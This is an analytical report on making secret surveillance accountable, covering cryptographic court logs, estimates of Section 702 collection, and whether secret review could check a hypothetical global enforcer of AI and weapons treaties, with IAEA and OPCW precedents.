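Each court publishes only the sum of its column. The three sums add up to the correct total of 20, but no court can learn how many orders any judge issued unless all three pool their pieces.

### One order, step by step

Suppose the FBI suspects an accountant in Denver of laundering money and wants six months of his email. The judge who approves the request signs an order and posts a commitment to it on the log, along with the date its secrecy expires. The judge can also post facts from the cover sheet if they wouldn't warn the accountant.

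The FBI then writes its request to the email company. It posts a commitment to the request and a zero-knowledge proof that the request fits the judge's order. If the FBI had changed the account name, it couldn't produce a valid proof, and anyone reading the log could see that.

The company receives the order, the request and the random number the FBI used to make its commitment. It checks the judge's signature and confirms that the request matches the commitment the FBI posted. It then posts a commitment to the emails it is handing over, with a proof that they fall within the order, and sends the emails to the FBI.

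The courts publish totals about every six months. Each judge splits figures such as the number of orders sent to Google into twelve pieces, one for each regional appeals court, and the twelve courts calculate the national total together. Technology companies already publish counts of government requests, but according to *Cloud Digital Forensic Readiness* (2025), these reports often differ in form, which makes them hard to combine.

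When the secrecy expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the commitment. MIT News' *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* points out that if the judge declines, the public can see the refusal.

In a district with few surveillance orders, a new log entry from the local judge might be enough to make a gang change its phones. Frankle and colleagues therefore let a judge sign as "some federal court", and let the FBI prove that its request matches one of the last 1,000 orders without identifying which.

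A FISC order against the shipyard engineer might stay secret forever, leaving the public with only the proofs and the totals. The commitments would also have to withstand attacks by foreign intelligence services for decades. The prototype's commitments rely on the limits of today's computers, but other types hide their contents even from an attacker with unlimited computing power.

### How well the prototype worked

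| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Add up one figure from 400 judges, using a simpler method | Just under 75 seconds |
| Add up one figure from 1,000 judges, through twelve appeals courts | Under 20 seconds |
| Create a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Check that two commitments have the same content | A few milliseconds |
| Check that a request matches one of 1,000 orders | About a third of a second |

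Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement in 2016, or about 76 a day. Even if each proof took two minutes, one computer could produce a day's worth in about two and a half hours.

Frankle and colleagues got these results by simulating all the judges on one 16-core computer with made-up data, and the 20-second figure excludes the time judges would need to send in their pieces. More complicated questions, such as how many courts issued more than ten orders for Google data, took tens of minutes with about 250 judges, which would still be fast enough for a twice-yearly report.

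A bigger limitation is that the prototype could prove only three simple statements: that somebody knows what a commitment contains, that two commitments have the same content, and that a commitment matches one on a list. This was enough to show that the FBI asked for the same email address the judge approved, but not that the emails the company handed over fell within the order. The design calls for that second proof, and the software could in principle support it.

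A program can easily check account names and dates, but legal standards are much harder to check. Hicks and colleagues point out that British police may get communications records only when this is "necessary and proportionate", a standard that no computer system can reliably enforce as a fixed rule. The NSA's 2009 test for whether someone was a foreigner abroad, "the totality of the circumstances", has the same problem. Under Section 702, an official could prove that an analyst filled in the form, but not that the analyst's judgment was sound.

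The proofs also depend on a one-time setup that uses secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could later forge proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues suggest that the Supreme Court, the courts' administrative office and other reputable institutions do the setup jointly, because a joint setup is safe as long as one participant destroys its share. Hicks and colleagues consider this setup a weakness. The weakness seems manageable, since a group that distrusts the government, such as the ACLU, could take part and wouldn't have to trust anyone else.

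### What the log would catch

In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. The system would make such forgery much harder, because no judge would have posted a commitment matching the forged orders. It would also expose a judge or agency that rewrote an existing order or backdated a new one.

Anyone could count the orders on the log and compare the count with the official total. The prototype's matching proof could also help establish how many requests the FISC approves unchanged, which the Justice Department and the courts count differently. If the government posted a commitment to each draft order, the court could prove how many final orders were identical to the drafts. This would settle the count, but it wouldn't show whether the changes to the other orders mattered. Other totals would be less reliable,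 because the 2018 design assumes that courts are honest and the joint calculation can't detect a false figure entered by a judge.

The log would also show when publication is overdue. For the orders that worried Smith, which courts had forgotten, a public list of expiry dates might be enough. It would help less with the FISC's ruling of March 17, 2026, which is still secret although everyone following the dispute knows it is overdue. But the public would have learned from a log entry in March that the ruling existed, without having to wait for a newspaper or a senator to mention it. Such an entry requires only a commitment and a date, with no zero-knowledge proofs or special setup, so the FISC could start almost immediately.

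### What it would miss

The FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page would have passed every check, because judges had signed the orders and a commitment doesn't show whether the statements in it are true. A commitment could still help an inspector later, because officials couldn't change their account of what they had told the court. If the four files that the FBI couldn't produce for Horowitz's auditors had ever existed, commitments to its supporting documents would have shown that, but they couldn't have recovered the files.

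The bulk collection of phone records would have passed too. The court approved it, the phone companies handed over what the orders required, and the dispute was over what "relevant" meant. Goldwasser and Park's version has more trouble with this than the 2018 system, because it can prove that officials followed a rule without revealing the rule. The public would learn that the NSA had complied with a secret interpretation, but not that the interpretation covered nearly every phone call in the country. Their design is more useful for preventing backdating and accounting for deleted records. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) notes more generally that using a log to prove nobody altered a record doesn't settle what the record establishes in law.

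Surveillance that nobody logs is the most serious gap, and Frankle and colleagues acknowledge it. They expect the agency and the company to watch each other, since each can see whether the other's entries match what it did. But if the two cooperate, they can post nothing or post consistent lies. To address this, they propose that a judge check the log when prosecutors use the evidence at trial. That is a reasonable safeguard for the Denver accountant, but most foreign intelligence never reaches a trial. President Bush's secret programs ran for years with the help of phone companies and would have left no trace on the log. Searches inside an agency are even harder to catch because no company sees them, and the FBI's filter tools let agents make searches that nobody counted.

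One partial remedy is to make the data unreadable unless someone logs the request. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) describes "transparent decryption", in which several trustees each hold part of a key and use it only after checking that the request is on the log, so nobody can unlock a message without leaving evidence. If the NSA stored the Ohio sales manager's reply this way, an FBI agent couldn't read it without creating an entry. The method can't protect messages that an agency also holds unencrypted, and it fails if enough trustees collude. It would also slow down urgent searches, so the FISC would have to decide how quickly trustees must respond.

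### Counting Americans in the Section 702 data

Since before Section 702 became law, members of Congress have wanted to know how many Americans' messages the government collects under it. Early versions of the law would have required regular estimates, but the Bush administration said these would be "impossible". In 2017 the Director of National Intelligence called an estimate "infeasible", because analysts would have to look up the people in the messages, intruding further on their privacy. He said he would welcome advice from anyone who knew a better way.

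*Estimating Incidental Collection in Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2022) proposes a way to estimate how many people in the United States have messages in the NSA's collection. The NSA knows which email addresses appear in the messages it has collected, but often not where their owners live. Email companies know roughly which of their users are in the United States, but not whose messages the NSA has. A joint calculation can count the addresses that appear on both lists without either side seeing the other's list or anyone learning which addresses were counted.

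The researchers wrote about 2,000 lines of code and tested it with four participants, each holding roughly 4 million made-up addresses. The test took about 24 minutes of computing time on a powerful server and missed about 8 percent of matches. Real lists could contain hundreds of millions or billions of addresses, but the researchers judged that much larger lists would be practical for a yearly report.

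The estimate would cover people in the United States rather than Americans as the law defines them, so it would include foreign visitors and leave out Americans abroad. An agency could also lower the total by leaving addresses off its list, since the method hides the list from everyone else. Even so, the method overcomes the objection that counting would require analysts to investigate each person. Restore the Fourth's *The NSA Promised a Public Estimate of Section 702 Surveillance* reproduces a later letter in which civil liberties groups were still asking for a figure.

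### What is in use, and what is still a design

MIT CSAIL (2018) reported that Smith hoped court administrators would "embrace" the 2018 idea once somebody turned the prototype into a working system. No court appears to have embraced the idea.

The web already uses public logs on a large scale to record the certificates used to verify a site's identity. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) shows that the checking built into Chrome gives strong guarantees only if somebody audits every certificate. The contents of the log also determine whom people can blame. Full certificates can expose a company that vouched for the wrong site, while the log operator's receipts can expose only the operator. Similarly, a surveillance log that recorded only dates would show that something had gone wrong, but not which official was responsible.

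Hicks and colleagues built two prototypes of a system for checking British police requests for communications records. IPCO, which audits such requests afterward, could confirm that nobody had altered them, and the public could check IPCO's statistics. People could also find the requests about themselves. That would suit medical records, which the system also covers, but would tip off a spy still under surveillance.

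Work on verifying AI agreements has produced more designs than working systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes zero-knowledge proofs among the tools for confidential audits, but considers confidential computing especially promising. This uses special hardware to keep data hidden even while a program processes it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a trusted AI could read sensitive material and release only a harmless answer, such as whether video from a data center shows a violation. It estimated in June 2025 that this was one to four years away. An AI could also assess things that a mathematical proof can't establish, such as whether an application for a surveillance order seems to leave something out. But everyone would have to trust the AI, including its ability to resist manipulation by the people it was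 checking.

The logs that AI companies keep today are much more basic. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and some customers can arrange for it to retain nothing. On Google's Vertex AI service, logs of who accessed data are off unless the customer turns them on. An inspector who arrived two months after a violation might find nothing to check. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a draft standard for recording what AI agents do, would add receipts that outsiders can verify, but by its own account it has not fully solved how to keep the recorded material confidential. For now it recommends storing only a fingerprint of sensitive content in the permanent log.

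## What carries over to a global enforcer that monitors in secret

Logs and receipts of AI activity are most useful to somebody with the power to act on them. For weapons or AI systems that could kill a large part of humanity, some writers think that power must reach every country. They have in mind something like a global enforcer, a world authority with a narrow mandate to detect and stop catastrophic violations. No such body exists, so the evidence comes from the FISC and its foreign counterparts, where judges hear one side in secret, and from two international inspectorates, which governments have to let in. Applying this evidence to a global enforcer is partly guesswork.

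### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or gray (harmful in part). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. In his main example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Only a tiny share of people would want to destroy a city, but in a population of billions, that share is enough people to destroy hundreds of cities.

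His hypothesis is that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless states become able to stop almost any individual from carrying out a forbidden act, some form of global governance becomes able to stop states, or both. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

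To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software looks for suspicious activity and passes it to a human officer. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true or that the world should build this system. He worries that surveillance would protect despots, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. Even a system on standby would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism". But he thinks a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic.

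He says little about who would review the monitoring officers' decisions, except that software and human overseers would monitor them. In a footnote, he suggests showing suspicious footage, with identities hidden, to 100 random citizens, and passing it to the authorities if at least ten think it deserves investigation. He also suggests that several independent parties should have to approve the system before it can operate, and that each decision maker should see only the information they need. He doesn't explain what evidence those parties would get or how they could check it. He admits that he wrote "almost nothing" in the article about the downsides of such powers, so he left this gap on purpose.

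### A draft treaty without a court

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes into much more detail. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far smarter than people would probably cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would ban training AI systems with more than a fixed amount of computation. It would also ban keeping computing power equal to more than 16 high-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

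An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would run the agreement with the help of a technical body. There would be no court. The Council would have to agree unanimously to inspect a suspected site, and the country concerned would then have 24 hours to let inspectors in. A member could respond to credible evidence of a forbidden project with "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to airstrikes. The member would have to explain the action publicly as soon as security allowed. The Council would review afterwards whether the action had been necessary, proportionate and properly aimed.

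This is more review than Bostrom offers, and more than exists now. No international body approved the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, which the draft lists among its precedents. But the reviewers would be the two governments most likely to have ordered the action, and a later finding can't undo an airstrike. The draft also provides no advocate for the people under suspicion.

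The world body would also have no spies of its own. Scher and colleagues thought giving it spies would be unprecedented and unnecessary, so they would have it rely on members' intelligence agencies. A reviewer would therefore depend on those agencies for many of the facts, much as the FISC does. The reviewer might get even less, because agencies that share secrets commonly forbid the recipient to pass them on without permission. Scher and colleagues note that this rule can prevent sharing even with oversight bodies.

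### Why every alarm would pass

Suppose a global enforcer monitors a million sites, ten of which are breaking the rules. Its detector catches 99 percent of breaches and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent sites. It will flag about ten guilty sites and 1,000 innocent ones, so only about 1 percent of flagged sites are guilty.

Suppose that missing a breach is 10,000 times as bad as searching an innocent site. If the chance of guilt is *p*, the average harm is 10,000 × *p* from refusing a search and 1 − *p* from approving it. Approval is better whenever *p* is above 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01 percent, so the reviewer should refuse a search only when more than 99.99 percent sure that the site is innocent. The flagged sites have a 1 percent chance of guilt, about 100 times the threshold, so the reviewer should approve every search, even though an ordinary judge would probably think that chance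 far too low.

Lower estimates of the danger make little difference. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critical forum post, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. But if only one site in the million were guilty, the chance of guilt at a flagged site would be about 0.1 percent, still ten times the threshold. The enforcer would also have little reason to keep its detector accurate. With ten guilty sites, it could flag almost one in ten innocent sites, or nearly 100,000, and a reviewer who followed this rule would still approve every search.

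A ratio of 10,000 is low for the disasters Bostrom has in mind. Fifteen percent of the world's population is about 1.2 billion people. If a missed breach had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing that many, it would kill 1.2 million people on average. Even if a wrongful search were as bad as a tenth of a death, the ratio would be 12 million to one. At that ratio, the reviewer should approve searches even of sites that the detector had cleared, because about one in 10 million of those is guilty, so the evidence would no longer affect the decision.

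Bostrom expects public opinion to move in the same direction. He thinks many people would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter if easily made bombs had destroyed a few great cities. The 1,010 sites have the same ratio of innocent to guilty.

The arithmetic follows from its assumptions, but the claim that real reviewers would reason this way is an inference. It has some support from the national record, where American and British judges were reluctant to stop surveillance even after serious breaches, though the stakes were far lower.

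### Giving the reviewer something to decide

The calculation assumes that a refusal is final and that a full search is the only option, but neither has to be true. The officers in Bostrom's scenario can first ask a person for an explanation or a better view of what they are doing, then send an inspector, and arrest only someone who keeps refusing to stop.

Suppose the enforcer has two milder checks. First, it compares a site's electricity use with the work the site has declared, which it can do in secret. Then it asks the operator for records while inspectors watch the exits. Suppose also that each check clears nine in ten of the innocent sites that reach it and, as an assumption for now, none of the guilty ones.

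| Stage | Innocent sites left | Guilty sites left | Chance that a site is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the detector | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| After the electricity check | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| After the records check | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The reviewer can now refuse a full search without letting a guilty site go. The reviewer has to decide whether the enforcer has tried the milder check and, if not, whether there is a good reason to skip it. A refusal causes a few days' delay, which matters only if the breach could do harm that soon. The Dutch review board already applies a similar test and does refuse requests, but its decisions don't put a billion lives at stake.

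Real checks sometimes clear guilty sites. At 10,000 to one, it would be better to search all 1,010 sites if the two checks together wrongly cleared more than about one guilty site in 100. A site that passes should therefore stay under observation. Asking for records also warns a guilty operator. The draft treaty partly deals with this by letting officials watch a site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it during the 24 hours before access. That works better for chips than for software, which can be sent out over a cable.

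A limit on inspections would also give the reviewer a reason to refuse requests. The draft allows at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. If 500 of the flagged sites were in one country, approving a weak request would use up an inspection that a stronger request might need. A wrongful search would then increase the risk of missing a breach, so even a reviewer who cared only about preventing catastrophe would have to be selective. This too is inference, since nobody has tried this arrangement.

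### What a national court leans on

Much of what has restrained secret surveillance has come from outside the FISC and its foreign counterparts. In the table below, the middle column gives evidence from national cases, and the last column is a guess about a global enforcer.

| Outside check | What it did | What a world body might have |
|---|---|---|
| A legislature that can let powers expire | Congress let Section 702 lapse in 2026 | The draft AI treaty has no end date, but emergency changes to its limits lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval |
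| Other courts | The Second Circuit rejected the bulk phone records program in 2015 | National courts, if the enforcer needs their governments' help |
| A press outside its reach | The *Guardian*, a British paper, published a secret American court order | Reporters everywhere, but an enforcer that monitored everyone could find their sources |
| Companies that can refuse | An unnamed party won changes to a Section 702 directive | Companies that refuse might look guilty |
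| Foreign judges | European judges ruled against Britain and Sweden in 2021 | None, if the enforcer covers every country |

Losing the press would probably do the most damage, since the public learned of whole secret programs through leaks. A journalist in one country can often publish another country's secrets safely. Under a world authority, that journalist might have nowhere safe to publish.

The UN created the office of the Ombudsperson after a defeat in the European courts, which is a hopeful precedent for the role of local judges. Those judges had influence because the UN needed European governments to freeze assets. An enforcer with its own police wouldn't need anyone's cooperation, so requiring it to work through national authorities would preserve a check that has worked at least once.

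The right to leave the draft AI treaty is a weak check on an abusive enforcer. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them unusable. Other countries could still attack it if they had credible evidence that it was developing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues have a good reason for these terms, since a single country could endanger everyone.

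Rival governments could also act as a check on a world body, which the FISC lacks. Under the draft, the United States and China each run their own verification, and the technical body must give both of them everything it learns. If American officials made a false accusation about a Chinese data center, China would have the facts to answer it. That is a better check than an amicus who can't speak to the target.

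But the rivalry protects only people a powerful government wants to defend. The two countries might easily agree to search a laboratory in Kenya. Neither has much reason to speak up for a dissident scientist whose own government is glad to have him under suspicion.

### A narrower job, but only for some dangers

A global enforcer's reviewer could have an easier job than the FISC in some respects. A FISC judge has to decide whether someone is probably an agent of a foreign power, which can mean weighing friendships, travel and conversations, while an inspector who enforces a limit on chips mostly has to count them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that physical access to data centers can often make up for verification technology that isn't ready yet. Tamper-proof logs also work better for a numerical limit than for a broad legal standard.

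The advantage depends on which danger the enforcer is watching for. Enriching uranium and training the largest AI systems take large, conspicuous equipment, but Bostrom's hardest cases don't. If one person could make a deadly virus in a kitchen, the enforcer would have to monitor people in their homes, which is why he imagines everyone wearing a camera.

Even for AI, the limit is hard to keep narrow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip within three years to give the same protection, and inspectors would end up monitoring home computers. To prevent this, the draft also restricts research that would "materially advance" AI toward superintelligence. It suggests interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some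 organizations. Officials at the technical body would decide what counts as restricted research. The history of the word "relevant" shows that officials can stretch a term a long way when nobody outside sees how they interpret it.

Monitoring how people use existing AI systems would be more intrusive still. Scher and colleagues considered this less urgent because the systems of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. That reason has weakened quickly, since AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' research. Checking whether a user is asking an AI to design a better AI may require reading what the user types. The enforcer would then need access to private speech after all, and its reviewer would need privacy rules much like the FISC's.

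### Inspectorates that keep secrets

The two best precedents are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Both handle confidential information and have dealt with governments that didn't want to be inspected, though neither monitors countries in secret.

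| | IAEA | Chemical weapons | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a special or challenge inspection? | The agency, sometimes acting on members' intelligence | Any member state | The Council, on its own or at a member's request |
| Who can stop it? | In practice, the country concerned, by refusing | Three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council | The United States or China |
| How does it protect secrets? | Staff must keep them and can face criminal penalties | The country can shield anything unrelated to the treaty | Inspectors pass on only what bears on the treaty |

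According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA collects encrypted data from more than 1,400 cameras and has over 23,000 seals on nuclear material and equipment. It still publishes regular, detailed reports, so keeping a factory's secrets doesn't require hiding how inspections work in general. The agency has also used satellite images and documents from member states, for example about Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. When intelligence pointed to undeclared plutonium in North Korea, the IAEA demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused and later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A more careful reviewer wouldn't have helped there, because the agency's problem was access.

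The Chemical Weapons Convention does much better than the draft AI treaty at keeping countries from blocking inspections. The draft would let the United States veto an inspection of its own data center. Under the convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all the Executive Council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it, which they can do only if they find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither country in the dispute may take part in that decision. The FISC works the other way around, because the government normally needs a judge's approval before it can search.

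The convention also protects the accused country. Inspectors must use the least intrusive method that will do the job in time. Afterwards, the Council considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and can consider making it pay some of the cost. Every member receives the final report. These rules would be an excellent model for a global enforcer, except that they have never been used. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997.

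Governments may fear revealing their sources, provoking a counter-accusation or looking foolish if inspectors find nothing, but these explanations are guesses. The record does show that a strong right to inspect can go unused for decades. The OPCW's Director-General told its Council in October 2025 that staff can't start any investigation on their own, so they can't use this right themselves. Inspections would also face practical obstacles, since 51 of the 193 members hadn't named an airport or other point of entry for inspectors by May 2025.

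Members have preferred milder steps. They have asked the OPCW for special missions in countries including Syria, Ukraine and Britain. In March 2026, five European countries used the convention's clarification procedure to ask Russia about its conduct. Russia replied eight days later, within the ten-day limit, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026), and France wrote to the Council about the matter again in May. So there is evidence that governments will use the lower steps of a graded system, but very little that they will use the highest ones.

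Majority voting has helped the OPCW keep working. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that takes a hard line on Russia, examined the OPCW's votes in *OPCW Member States Must Counter Russian Obstruction* (2021). It found that Russia had delayed decisions since 2017 but hadn't stopped the organization's work, because decisions need a two-thirds majority, which no single member can block.

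Syria shows both the value and the limits of inspection. The OPCW's staff said for years that the Assad government's declaration of its chemical weapons was inaccurate and incomplete. They were right, but this was confirmed only after the government fell. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts from the old regime told the OPCW about undeclared items at one location (OPCW 2026). Poor security delayed a visit until 2026. On June 15, 2026, the new authorities added facilities, munitions and storage sites to the declaration, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR), a monitoring group.

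The inspectors' doubts usefully kept the question open, but they needed insiders to point to the hidden items. Insiders also found most of the FISC's known breaches. The draft AI treaty addresses this by offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families and banning retaliation against people who report forbidden AI work or treaty violations. A global enforcer would need the same protection for staff who report that the enforcer itself has lied to its reviewer.

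### Could such a review work?

The best argument that a secret court could check such an enforcer is that searching a building usually shows whether the suspicion was right. A mistaken wiretap may never come to light, but inspectors who enter a data center either find the forbidden chips or don't, and two rival governments can both see the result. If the milder checks raise the chance of guilt to 50 percent, seven empty searches in a row would happen by luck less than 1 percent of the time, so a reviewer could notice quite soon if somebody was exaggerating the evidence. If the chance of guilt were 1 percent, it would take more than 450 empty searches to raise the same suspicion.

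So the reviewer could track how often the enforcer's searches find violations, demand better evidence if they keep finding nothing, and insist on the milder steps except in a real emergency. It wouldn't have to guess better than the enforcer about each site. Because violations can be counted and the number of searches is limited, this might be a better check than the FISC has on the NSA. Each part of this design is familiar, but no institution has ever combined them.

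The best argument against such a review is that it would be weakest when it mattered most. In an emergency the enforcer would skip the milder steps and act first, and the reviewer would have to judge an airstrike after the fact. An agency with a poor score could say that the chips had left the building an hour earlier, and at 10,000 to one the reviewer could hardly risk disbelieving it. The reviewer would also get its facts from people who wanted the search. In the Beth case, it took a BBC reporter's recordings to expose MI5's false account. If the same happened inside a world authority, there might be no outsider with recordings. And if somebody captured the authority, as Bostrom fears, its reviewer would be one of the first people they replaced.

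Secret oversight of a global enforcer seems more likely to work when the enforcer monitors large, countable things such as chip clusters and enrichment plants, because a rival government can check its findings. It seems less likely to work when the enforcer watches individuals, because almost everything that has exposed abuses of that kind came from outside the system, and a world body would have fewer people and institutions outside it. Both judgments are extrapolations from national courts and from inspectorates that operate openly.

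Researchers could test an important part of the argument at little expense by giving retired judges invented search requests, some with planted faults. They would tell half the judges that a missed violation might lead to one death and the other half that it might lead to a billion. If the second group approved many more of the faulty requests, a global enforcer would need fixed standards of evidence that its reviewer couldn't relax when the stakes are high.
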